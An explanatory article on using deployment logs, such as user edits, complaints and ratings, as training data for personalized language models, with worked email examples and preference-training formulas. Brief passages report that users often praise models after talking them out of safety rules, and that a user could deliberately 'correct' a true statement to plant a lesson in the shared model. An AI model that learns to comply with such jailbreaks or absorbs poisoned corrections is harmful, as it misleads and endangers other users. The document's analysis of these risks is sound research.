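# Learning from user corrections: deployment logs as training data for personalized AI models

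## What user corrections are and how a model can learn from them

Learning from user corrections means improving a deployed language model with its users' reactions. Users rewrite the model's drafts, complain about mistakes, rephrase their requests, and click thumbs up or down. The company that runs the model can store these reactions, along with the requests and responses, in a record called a deployment log. A correction is anything a user does that shows how a response should have been different. Developers can train on corrections to change the model for everyone or to fit its behavior to the person who made them.

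### One email, four traces

For example, a purchasing manager might paste an order confirmation into an assistant and ask for an email to a supplier whose shipment is late. The draft opens with an exclamation mark and good wishes for the weekend, takes four paragraphs to reach the point, and gives the due date as Thursday instead of Tuesday, as in the confirmation. The manager cuts the draft to three formal sentences, corrects the date, adds that the warehouse closes at noon on Friday, and sends it. A week later, the assistant writes another chatty draft for a different supplier, and the manager makes much the same edits.

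The edited text is the most informative record a correction can leave. An edit is a change the user makes directly to the model's output, and comparing the two versions shows word for word what this user was willing to send. People often can't supply that information in advance. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of email writing with AI, participants struggled to put the tone they wanted into words, and seven of eight found the preset tone categories of existing tools too rigid or not expressive enough. But an edit doesn't show why the user made it. The manager's new text doesn't show which change was a matter of taste (the tone), which fixed an error (the date) and which added new information (the warehouse hours). People also stop editing when the text is good enough, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) notes that an edited response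 may still be far from the best one.

Instead of editing the draft, the manager could write back. A follow-up message is whatever the user writes next, whether or not it contains a correction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the corrections in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, into four types. In the email case, the manager might rephrase the request, say that the date is wrong, say that it is wrong and should be Tuesday, or ask for something the draft left out. Such messages often give the reason for the correction, but they don't include the finished email the manager had in mind. It can also be unclear whether a message is a correction, since "make it shorter" can be a complaint or simply the next step in the work. Praise isn't a reliable sign of a good response either. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS requests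 that led to praise were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, with the praise as encouragement.

A rating is simpler but less informative, because a thumbs-down on the supplier email doesn't show whether the user objected to the greeting, the length or the date. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tested how reliable such ratings are using real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Paid crowdworkers judged 82.5 percent of the unrated replies to be good, compared with 53 percent of those that users had flagged as nonsensical. The flags are therefore informative, but either about half of them were mistaken or the users noticed something that the crowdworkers missed.

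Users can also accept a draft silently, as when the manager sends the chatty draft unchanged. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of people answering email on their phones, participants composed 30 percent of the emails entirely from AI suggestions and changed nothing afterwards. Silent acceptance is sometimes indifference. Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) showed that people readily took suggestions they only loosely agreed with. But users sometimes do approve of the text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote their own paragraph, edited an AI version until they were satisfied, and then preferred the AI version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases. Convenience hardly explains this preference, since they had already written a paragraph themselves.

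Engineers still have to label silence, and they don't agree on how. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) counted an exchange with Amazon's Alexa as a success whenever they found no sign of failure. The code-completion system in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* logs a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds.

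### How a correction changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and therefore to every possible email. The response on the screen is one sample from that distribution. For the supplier email, the model is likely to produce the chatty version and unlikely to produce the three-sentence one. Learning from the correction means making the three-sentence version more likely and the chatty version less likely.

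The most direct way for a model to learn from a correction is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer pairs the original request with the manager's edited email and treats the edited version as the right answer. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make it more likely to produce this email and others like it. The model learns to imitate everything in the example, including the warehouse hours.

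Data requirements are lower for preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same request, one marked as better. The draft and its edited version form such a pair without any extra work. Training raises the probability of the edited email relative to the draft, so the edited email has to be an improvement but need not be good. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert explains that comparisons are appealing because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

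Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of correct answers. Each response the model produces gets a reward, a number meant to measure how good it is, and training makes high-reward responses more frequent. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a worked example from a code editor that suggests the programmer's next change. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. One acceptance offsets three rejections, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. The reward used in production is more complicated but works on the same principle.

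For the email, the natural reward is based on the amount of editing: the less the manager edits, the higher the reward. Misra and colleagues observe that a single edit therefore supplies all three kinds of training signal: an example, a preference pair and a reward. The users in their experiments are simulated by language models that are given particular preferences. A manager who has given up on fixing the drafts also makes no edits, so bad drafts can receive a high reward.

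A model can adapt to a user's preference without any of this training if the preference is in its context, which is all the text it receives along with a request. Adding the line "this user wants short, formal emails" immediately makes such emails more likely, and deleting it removes the effect. A change to the weights persists and affects everyone who uses that model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect of context to train the weights. A model often answers better once it has seen the user's follow-up message, so the method compares the model's probabilities with and without that message and trains the weights toward the probabilities with it. The paper's general improvements come from about 14,000 real WildChat conversations, and its personalization results come from simulated users.

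### For everyone or for one person

Most users of an assistant share one set of weights, called the shared model. Pooled training updates the shared model using feedback from many people. Personal learning changes behavior for only one user, through a written profile, stored facts or a small set of separate weights. The manager's single edit contains three changes that should not all be learned in the same way.

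| Change to the email | As a lesson for the shared model | As a lesson about this user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty to short and formal | Wrong for people who like a warm tone | Right, at least for suppliers |
| Thursday to Tuesday, as in the order confirmation | Right: the model had the document and misread it | Wrong as a stored fact, since the next order has another date |
| Warehouse closes at noon on Friday, from the manager's own knowledge | Wrong: it rewards making up details | Useful until the hours change |

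Real logs mix corrections that should apply to everyone with corrections that should not. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) extracted complaints and revision requests from real conversations and used a language model to classify whether each one should apply to all future users with the same question. The model classified 47.9 percent as applying to all of them. It rejected one from a user who had asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan, since other people asking for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. A human annotator checked 165 of the classifications and agreed with 86 percent, so the estimate of roughly half seems sound for this kind of conversation.

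Some user corrections add information that the model was never given. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 real patient encounters. It estimates that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support, such as something the clinician had seen but nobody had recorded. Even if the clinician is right, a model trained on the edited notes learns to write down findings it has no evidence for.

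Taste and improvement are harder to tell apart than the table implies. Jeong and colleagues had three nurse practitioners label each of 25 simulated edits as "global" or "personal". All three agreed on only 16. An automatic tagger matched the experts' majority on 13 of the 25, about as many as random guessing would. When the researchers removed the supposedly personal edits from the training data, two of the three models they tested generally lost some of their gains in matching what clinicians write, which suggests that some of the edits that looked like taste were useful to others.

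That seems plausible for the email too. Taking four paragraphs to reach the point is arguably a fault in any business letter, and if thousands of managers cut those paragraphs, their edits may be evidence about the model's default. In Misra and colleagues' account, a model learns personal preferences from one person's logs and general preferences from many people's. But pooling logs doesn't resolve disagreements between users. If half want warmth and half want formality, there may be no single tone that suits both.

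### Users compared with paid annotators

The established way to collect preference data is to pay people to compare or grade responses under written instructions, then train on the results. Lambert says a typical contract costs about $500,000, and that much of the data in the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that suppliers contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade answers. One supplier, Handshake, has reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from this work. The 75 expert judgments behind the 25 edits above took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each.

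Users correct a model's output without being paid because they need the result, such as an email they have to send. Misra and colleagues assume that edits are of reasonable quality because users have this stake in the result. Users also know things an annotator can't, such as how their firm writes to its suppliers. There are also a great many users, and Cursor's suggestion model alone handles over 400 million requests a day.

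Unlike paid annotators, users get no instructions, nobody checks their work, and some are hostile. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent of BlenderBot 3's users held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The users who give feedback also don't represent everyone. Only 31 percent of BlenderBot 3's users ever rated a reply, and its users were all supposed to be adults in the United States. Paid annotators are not a representative sample of users either, and Lambert lists as an open question whether the labels they make at work transfer to the people who use the product.

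User corrections also differ from annotations in consent. Annotators agree to produce training data, but a manager fixing an email is only trying to get a shipment. The public research collections asked users for consent. BlenderBot 3's users agreed to terms that allowed the release of selected conversations, and WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs.

An LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two responses is better, is cheaper than an annotator and needs no user, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason not to rely on it alone. They had a large model revise faulty responses from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. It resolved the complaint in 89 percent of cases with the feedback and 70 percent without. When only the revision made with feedback worked, a judge preferred it 34 percent of the time. The exact figures for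 real conversations are uncertain because a language model also decided whether the complaint was resolved, and human checks agreed with it only weakly. Those checks agreed well on errors the researchers had planted themselves. There, the judge did better but still chose correctly in only 54.6 percent of the cases where only the revision made with feedback worked. Users apparently notice faults that a strong model misses both when revising and when judging.

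### From chatbots that asked to models that retrain within hours

The idea is older than today's assistants. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimated from each reply whether its partner was satisfied. When the partner seemed satisfied, the chatbot stored their words as an example to imitate. Otherwise it apologized and asked, "What should I have said instead?" With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding the material from these conversations raised its accuracy at picking the right reply among 20 options from 30.3 to 39.7 percent. With 131,000 examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points. The partners in that study were paid crowdworkers, whereas Ponnusamy and colleagues used data from millions of Alexa customers. When Alexa failed on "play maj and dragons", some people tried again with "play imagine dragons", and the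 system learned from such retries to rewrite the failed request for everyone. In live tests it cut the defects it targeted by more than 30 percent. Three years later, the Alexa paper *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) addressed a side effect of this method. Once the system rewrites requests, customers react to the rewrites, so the next round of training data reflects the system's earlier fixes.

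Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) argued for releasing a chatbot to the public partly so that it could learn from the people who used it. In an evaluation by Xu and colleagues, a successor trained on those conversations gave good responses 94.4 percent of the time, up from 85.3 percent. Later work focused more on the individual. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combined a user's long-term history with reactions to single responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that is trained on rewards derived from real users' reactions and can be updated every five hours. Each cycle takes in billions of tokens of interaction, too many for people to read, so software has to score the reactions. In the purchasing manager's case, the software would have to determine whether the correction is evidence of what the model should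 do, using only the request, the order confirmation and two versions of an email, with no note explaining why the second differs from the first.

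## Finding corrections in conversation logs

Deployment logs don't mark which messages are corrections. If a user writes "No, the due date is Tuesday," the log stores that message in the same way as "Now write one to the freight company." A developer who wants to train a model on corrections has to find them first, and a million conversations are too many to sort by hand. In practice, a language model reads each conversation and finds and labels the user's reactions to earlier responses.

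### From a conversation to a list of corrections

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduced the labels that Liu and colleagues later adopted. The paper defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last response. It uses four negative types adapted from Petrak and colleagues (2023) and adds praise as a fifth type. The examples below come from the instructions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a labeling model in 2026. The counts come from real conversations that one of the researchers labeled by hand for the 2024 paper.

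| Type of feedback | Example | Cases found by hand | What a developer learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | What the user meant to ask for |
| Pointing out an error, with a fix | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | 18 | What was wrong and what should replace it |
| Pointing out an error, without a fix | "That is incorrect" | 13 | Only that something was wrong |
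| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | What the user doubted or found missing |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 | That the user was satisfied |

The labeling model receives a conversation and descriptions of the five types. For each piece of feedback, it returns a quotation from the user and a label. In the 2024 version, a short script checks that the quoted words occur in one of the user's messages and that the label is one of the five, and discards any result that fails either check. This removes invented quotations but can't detect a wrong label. For the manager's conversation, the output would be the message about Tuesday, labeled as an error with a fix. The developer can then link that message to the draft that had the wrong date.

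The descriptions of the types were essential. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out the types and asked the same model, Mixtral, to find any text that revealed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the feedback that the researcher had marked by hand. The model often picked the user's opening request, which can't be a reaction to anything. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help, since it gave the top score to more than 96 percent of its findings.

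Liu and colleagues found that five of 443 messages fit more than one type, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". The boundaries between types have also changed. In 2024, asking for clarification meant asking for something the response should have included, but in the 2026 instructions it means expressing doubt or wanting the model to check its answer.

Complaints help a model more when they include the fix. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a language model write complaints in the style of a hurried user. Complaints that included the fix raised the share of errors a small model repaired by about 32 percentage points, compared with 17 points for complaints that only named the problem and 10 for those that only called the answer wrong. The users were simulated and their complaints were always justified, so real complaints are probably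 less useful on average.

### How often users correct a model

The hand-labeled conversations came from LMSYS, a public collection of chats with many models. The researcher read the first 300 that had more than one user message and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223, or about one in three. Praise was rare, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because correcting the model helps users get a better answer and thanking it doesn't.

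Users also leave many errors uncorrected. In 100 conversations with the chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019, earlier researchers marked 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compare this with LMSYS and conclude that feedback has become more common as people have come to expect more from models. That may be true, but the people talking to the 2019 chatbot were crowdworkers paid to make conversation, who had less reason to insist on a good answer than someone who needs it for their own work.

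Meta's *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* gives a larger-scale estimate for WildChat, using GPT-4o to classify user messages in multi-turn conversations. Opening requests made up 27.07 percent of the messages, and new requests made up another 40.40 percent. Re-attempts with feedback, in which the user returns to the same task and adds something about what they want, made up 26.51 percent. Another 4.77 percent repeated a request without adding anything, and 1.25 percent were praise. Opening requests can't contain feedback, and when they are excluded, re-attempts with feedback make up a little over a third of the messages.

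After the fifth turn, the share of re-attempts with feedback rises to 83.15 percent. Users may have been dissatisfied with a smaller share of responses, because GPT-4o received only the user's first request and the current one, without the response in between, and its instructions counted any revised request as feedback. In one real example, a user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay wrote "i said 2000 + word", which is clearly a correction. In another, the user asked what wearing a hood signifies in a particular world, then how its social classes interpret it. The paper counts the second question as a re-attempt with feedback, but it could easily come from someone who liked the first answer and wanted to know more.

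Long conversations are also unrepresentative, because most users who got what they needed have left by the fifth turn, and those who remain are often still working on the same task. Using human labels, Liu and colleagues confirmed that feedback becomes common late in a conversation, where more than half of the messages contain it. But a share measured on long conversations can't be applied to all conversations.

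Users of AI agents have more to object to, since agents edit files and run commands as well as answer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from programmers who had opted into public logging. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users pushed back in about 46 percent of their messages, meaning they redirected the agent, rejected or undid its work, or reported that the result didn't work. Including the times they interrupted the agent, the figure was 50.2 percent.

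That definition is broad too. It includes users who change their minds, as in "on second thought, skip the tests", which no agent could have anticipated. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) focused on actions that the user objected to and that the agent could have avoided. This narrower definition is more useful for training, because a change of mind doesn't show what the agent should have done earlier. The programmers in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code. The collection usually omits sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, so some of the worst failures are missing.

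*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower number for a wider range of agent tasks. Explicit corrections appeared in 38.7 percent of sessions with more than one user message, and 36 percent of those corrections came right after the agent had used a tool. The most common complaint by far was that the agent had lost track of something the user had said earlier. A quarter of the 16,000 sessions came from SWE-chat and half from the researchers' own assistant.

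The two results are hard to reconcile. The typical session in Lv and colleagues' data had ten user messages, and if users pushed back in nearly half of them, almost every such session would contain a correction. The results probably differ because Lv and colleagues searched for words such as "wrong", "error" and "fix". A keyword search misses "I meant the other file", and it counts "fix the login page" even when the user is assigning new work. It also found corrections in 2 percent of the sessions with only one user message, where there was no response yet to correct. Neither figure reliably estimates how often agents make mistakes, but both indicate that corrections are plentiful.

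Some evidence suggests that pushback reflects real failures. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test that replays real coding sessions with new agents and a simulated user, found that agents that drew more corrections performed worse. Kim and colleagues replayed 89 real sessions with one agent instructed to avoid the actions the original user had objected to and another instructed to repeat them. The first agent scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, using a score that combines success with how few messages the user had to send. However, the simulated user was built from the same recordings as the instructions, so this result partly measures whether the simulation works.

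### How accurately software finds them

A labeling model's precision is the share of the messages it flags that contain feedback, and its recall is the share of all feedback that it finds. Neither was good in the three tests below, which all compared model labels with human labels on real conversations.

| Test | Labeling model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) | Mixtral | 43% | 58% |
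| Liu and colleagues, with the 2024 instructions | GPT-4o-mini | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, with new instructions | GPT-4o-mini | 61.1% | 35.9% |

In the first test, Mixtral flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the researcher's own labels, and it chose the right type for only 38 of those. Liu and colleagues set a harder test by labeling every user message after the first in 109 conversations and having the model classify each one. With new instructions that included worked examples, the model found more of the feedback but still missed nearly two thirds of it, and almost four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. Conversation length seems to be part of the difficulty. With the same instructions, the model found 69.2 percent of the feedback in three-message excerpts that each ended in a known piece of feedback.

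The exact figures from the harder test should be read with some caution. GPT-4o-mini was right 55 percent of the time when choosing between praise, negative feedback and no feedback, but only 42 percent of the time when deciding whether there was any feedback, although merging two of the three options should make the task easier. The two tasks were probably scored differently. Either way, the results don't support using the labels without further checks.

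Some of the errors are disagreements about what counts as feedback. One user said they were interested in how the model worked, got a general description, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this as a request for clarification, while the researcher had considered it a new question. People disagree about such cases too. Researchers measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a message contained feedback at all was 0.65 between Don-Yehiya and colleagues' two annotators and 0.70 between Liu and colleagues'.

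Better models and clearer definitions make labeling more reliable. Baumann and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether a programmer was pushing back. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, matched their final labels 79 percent of the time on that question, and 67 percent when it also had to name the kind of pushback. The larger GPT-5.4 reached 83 and 74 percent, but the researchers chose the small model because it was much cheaper. The model has to read the entire session up to each message it labels, and a session can contain hundreds of actions, so cost matters. The test covered only 100 messages, so the differences between models are approximate. A model that mislabels about one message in five is safer to use for estimating how common pushback is than for labeling individual training examples.

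False alarms do more damage than missed corrections, because they turn an ordinary next step into evidence against a response that the user had no objection to. Missing some corrections is tolerable in a log with millions of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from LMSYS, and if the precision on their test held throughout, a human would also have marked about 75,000 of them. But the misses aren't random. In the test, Mixtral never used the label for users pointing out an error without giving a fix, although the researcher had marked 13 such complaints. That label was among the two rarest in the full extraction, so a developer who relied on it would probably undercount blunt complaints.

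### What users praise and what they complain about

Even perfect labels would give a biased picture of what a good response is. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each of their two collections. In both collections, an automatic scorer rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers also read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Training on praised responses would therefore reward some of the behavior that a developer wants the model to avoid.

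The size of the problem depends on who uses the system. Liu and colleagues also scored the requests on qualities such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS, where many people come to test models and, as the praise showed, to break their safety rules, praised requests scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.31 for random ones. In WildChat, where people mostly do everyday tasks, praised requests scored 0.33 and random ones 0.31, and praise more often followed a good answer to a demanding request. A company can't tell which pattern its own logs will follow from either collection.

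Liu and colleagues found little sign that users complain mainly about refusals. If they did, a model trained on complaints would learn to refuse less. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of the responses sampled from LMSYS and less than 1 percent in WildChat, and responses that drew complaints were not noticeably more likely to be refusals than others. Most complaints are therefore about poor answers. The finding is less reassuring about praise, because a count of refusals misses the cases where a model complies with an improper request. The conversations are also with models from 2023 and earlier, and a model that refuses more often would presumably draw more complaints about refusals.

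### Separating general corrections from personal ones

Once the software has found a correction, a developer who wants to improve the shared model has to decide whether the correction should apply to other users. The filter described earlier, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to make this decision. It prompts a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to keep feedback that identifies a factual error, a flaw in logic, a safety problem or crucial missing information, and to reject feedback that is a matter of taste or depends on the user's own situation. The filter rejected the request to make a pasta recipe vegan, even though the request was legitimate.

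The filter kept 47.9 percent of the feedback. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions, agreed with 86.1 percent, considered 7.3 percent wrong, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the other 6.7 percent. The agreement rate may overstate the filter's accuracy, because the annotator saw the model's decision and reasoning before judging, and a plausible explanation is easy to agree with. A fairer test would have the annotator decide first. The filter still did better than the near-random tagger that Jeong and colleagues used on edits to clinical notes, perhaps because a written complaint often includes the reason for it.

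Applied to the purchasing manager's messages, the filter would keep the correction of the misread date and reject the warehouse hours, as it should. It would also reject a request to shorten the email, since the instructions list "Make it shorter" as an example of purely subjective feedback. That is reasonable for one user, but thousands of people asking for shorter emails would suggest that the model's usual emails are too long. The filter can't detect this pattern because it examines each complaint separately. A developer could recover some of this information by counting how often the same rejected complaint recurs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest using the rejected half of the feedback for personalization.

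The filter also has no instruction to verify that the user is right, only to judge whether the feedback identifies an error. A user who confidently "corrects" a true statement, whether by mistake or on purpose, could therefore supply a lesson for everyone.

### Are real corrections too noisy to learn from?

Liu et al. and Don-Yehiya et al. disagree about how useful the extracted corrections are, largely because they measured different things. Both groups compared responses a model wrote when given the user's complaint with responses it wrote without it.

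Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had led to complaints in LMSYS and WildChat, once with the original response and the complaint included and once with only the request. They then trained two small models on the results. On MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, training on responses written with the complaint gave higher scores than training on responses to randomly chosen requests in three out of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are more complex and about five times as long, it gave lower scores in all four. The largest drop was from 56.2 to 31.8.

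They offer two possible explanations. The lessons in the complaints might help with simple questions but not with hard ones. Or WildBench users may have already spelled out what they wanted, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow their instructions less closely. The second explanation fits the manager's case well. A model that has learned to expect complaints about long emails might shorten one even when the user has asked for every detail.

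Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue in a 2026 reply that the corrections are useful but the measurements fail to show it. They took 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the faulty responses, with and without the feedback. An LLM judge then checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. The share of revisions that did so rose from 70 percent without the feedback to 89 percent with it for the large model, Gemini 3 Flash, as noted earlier, and from 26 to 53 percent for the small one, Qwen3-8B. But for both models, when the judge compared the two revisions directly, it preferred the one made without feedback, much as in the earlier study.

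To find out whether the judge was wrong, the researchers looked only at cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge chose the corrected revision in 34 percent of the large model's 215 cases and 54 percent of the small model's 274. If an LLM judge prefers the uncorrected answer that often, a benchmark scored by one could show no benefit from feedback even when there is one. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for both of their benchmarks.

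The experiments with planted errors help explain how this happens. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by the planted error, it preferred the original at least 96.6 percent of the time, so it could detect the errors when nothing else had changed. But revisions differ in many other ways. Without feedback, the models made more changes to style and fewer to content, and the researchers believe the judge was rewarding the polish. Even when the model polished a response first and then applied the feedback, the judge still preferred a response that the model had polished twice.

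Judges also do worse on problems that they couldn't have solved themselves. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions written by the small model, where only one revision in each pair had repaired the planted error. It chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time on errors that it could repair without help, but only 72.2 percent of the time on errors that it could repair only with feedback. A model used to screen corrections before training is therefore most likely to misjudge the corrections that contain something new to it.

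The reply also has weaknesses, mostly in the real conversations. It relies on the language model to determine whether a revision solved the problem. Human checks agreed well with the model on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but only weakly on real conversations (kappa 0.24, based on 63 examples). The researchers call the measure an approximation for real conversations, since a complaint like "that's wrong" doesn't reveal what a correct answer would be. This uncertainty affects both the rise from 70 to 89 percent and the set of decisive cases, which the same model selected. In some of those cases, the supposedly corrected answer may not have been better, and the judge may have been right to reject it.

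The comparison is also somewhat uneven. The model that wrote one of the two revisions saw the user's complaint, and so did the model that checked whether a revision addressed it, so we would expect that revision to address the complaint more often. The judge that compared the revisions saw only the conversation before the complaint. Some of its apparent mistakes may therefore come from missing information about what the user wanted, which a more skilled judge would also have lacked. This still supports the claim that users supply information models don't have, but it weakens the claim that the judge is biased.

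Liu and colleagues had tried showing the complaint to the evaluator, a reward model that scored GPT-4o-mini's two versions. With only the request as input, the version written with the complaint scored higher 19 percent of the time in LMSYS and 9 percent in WildChat. With the complaint included, the figures rose to 48 and 44 percent. Much of the apparent harm from using feedback therefore came from leaving the user's wishes out of the evaluation. But even when they were included, using the feedback was no better than just asking a stronger model to answer again. One reason may be that they didn't filter out personal complaints. Another is that many of the complaints concerned mistakes by older models that GPT-4o-mini wouldn't have made anyway.

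The planted errors give good evidence that a justified complaint helps a model repair a response, and that LLM judges can overlook the repair. Real complaints probably help too, but how much is unknown. The reply also doesn't refute the WildBench result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual responses and didn't train any models on them. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but a model trained on a correction that improves one answer can still misapply it to other requests. The users who complained could best judge whether the revised answers were better, but neither group could ask them because both worked from stored conversations.

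## Learning from text that users edit

Edits are easier to find than complaints because the product already stores both the model's draft and the user's edited version. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, treat it as better than the draft, or reward the model for drafts that need less editing. Misra and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of which users each method suits. They tested it only on simulated users, and studies of real people suggest that several of its assumptions don't hold.

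### What an edit records

Misra and colleagues describe each log entry with four symbols. The context x is everything the model received, such as the manager's request and the order confirmation. The response y is the model's draft, and y′ is the text after the user's edit, which is the same as y if the user changes nothing. The edit cost c measures how much the user changed. In the experiments, it is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn y into y′, divided by the number of tokens in y. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

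Suppose part of the draft to the supplier reads, "Hope you have a lovely weekend! Could you tell us whether the shipment due on Thursday has left your warehouse?" The manager changes it to "Could you inform us whether the shipment due on Tuesday has left your warehouse?" If each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count, the draft has 20 tokens. The manager deleted six and replaced two, so the edit cost is 8/20, or 0.4. The cost can exceed 1 if a user adds a lot of text to a short draft.

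The cost reflects how much text changes, not how important the change is. The wrong date is the only error that could cause trouble with the supplier, but correcting it adds just 0.05 to the cost, while deleting the greeting adds 0.3. Moving text also raises the cost, even when the wording stays the same. Moving a 50-token paragraph can add up to 100 operations, 50 deletions and 50 insertions. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently reorganize notes that AI has drafted from recorded visits, for example by turning long paragraphs into bullet lists.

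### Three ways to train on one edit

In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to text y in context x. The reference model, π₀, is a fixed copy of that model from before training.

The simplest method is imitation. The developer adjusts the weights to maximize the average, over the whole log, of

log π(y′ | x)

In the example, the manager wrote only two of the 14 words in the text to imitate. The other 12 come from the model's draft. Imitation treats those 12 as equally good examples, whether the manager approved of them or just didn't bother to change them.

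A developer can instead treat the edit as a preference pair, in which y′ is better than y. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes the average of

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ) − log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] )

The first term in the square brackets measures how much more likely training has made the edit, and the second measures the same for the draft. Their difference measures how far training has shifted the model toward the edit over the draft. The positive number β scales this difference, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. All logarithms are natural.

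Before training, the model equals its reference, so both terms are zero. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training then shifts the model by 10 nats (units of natural logarithms) in favor of the edit, the odds of the edit against the draft grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Multiplying the shift by a β of 0.1 gives 1. Since σ(1) is 0.731, the loss falls to 0.313.

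The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even as the edit becomes less likely. If the edit's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the draft's falls by 15, the shift is still 10 nats and the loss is still 0.313, but the edit is now about 150 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other texts that the user never saw. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) attributes it to similarity between the two texts, which would put edits at risk, since most of them keep much of the draft. But *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that a small edit distance doesn't reliably predict the problem. Similarity between the model's internal representations of the two texts predicted it better.

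The similarity of the two texts is also an advantage. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that preference pairs teach best when the wanted differences make up a large share of the differences. Two emails written separately differ in many ways that don't matter, but the manager's two versions differ in only eight tokens, all changed on purpose. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) provides some support. Llama 3.1 8B learned more from pairs in which a revision addressed one highlighted passage than from ordinary pairs of ranked responses. However, the models trained on revisions had first been trained to imitate the fully revised responses, and the comparison model hadn't, so some of the advantage may come from that step.

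The third method uses the edit cost as a negative reward. The developer trains the model to minimize the average, over the responses it now writes, of

c(x, y) + β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

In this formula, c(x, y) is the average cost of users' edits to y. The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model. The log contains costs only for the model's past responses, so the developer first has to train another model to predict the cost of new ones. These predictions may be too optimistic for responses unlike any in the log, so the theory uses the highest cost consistent with the logged data. Misra and colleagues note that computing this maximum is impractical in general, and they left the third method out of their experiments.

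### What each method needs from users

The theory compares each trained model with an ideal one, π⁺, which makes a response less likely the more users would edit it:

π⁺(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(−c(x, y)/β)

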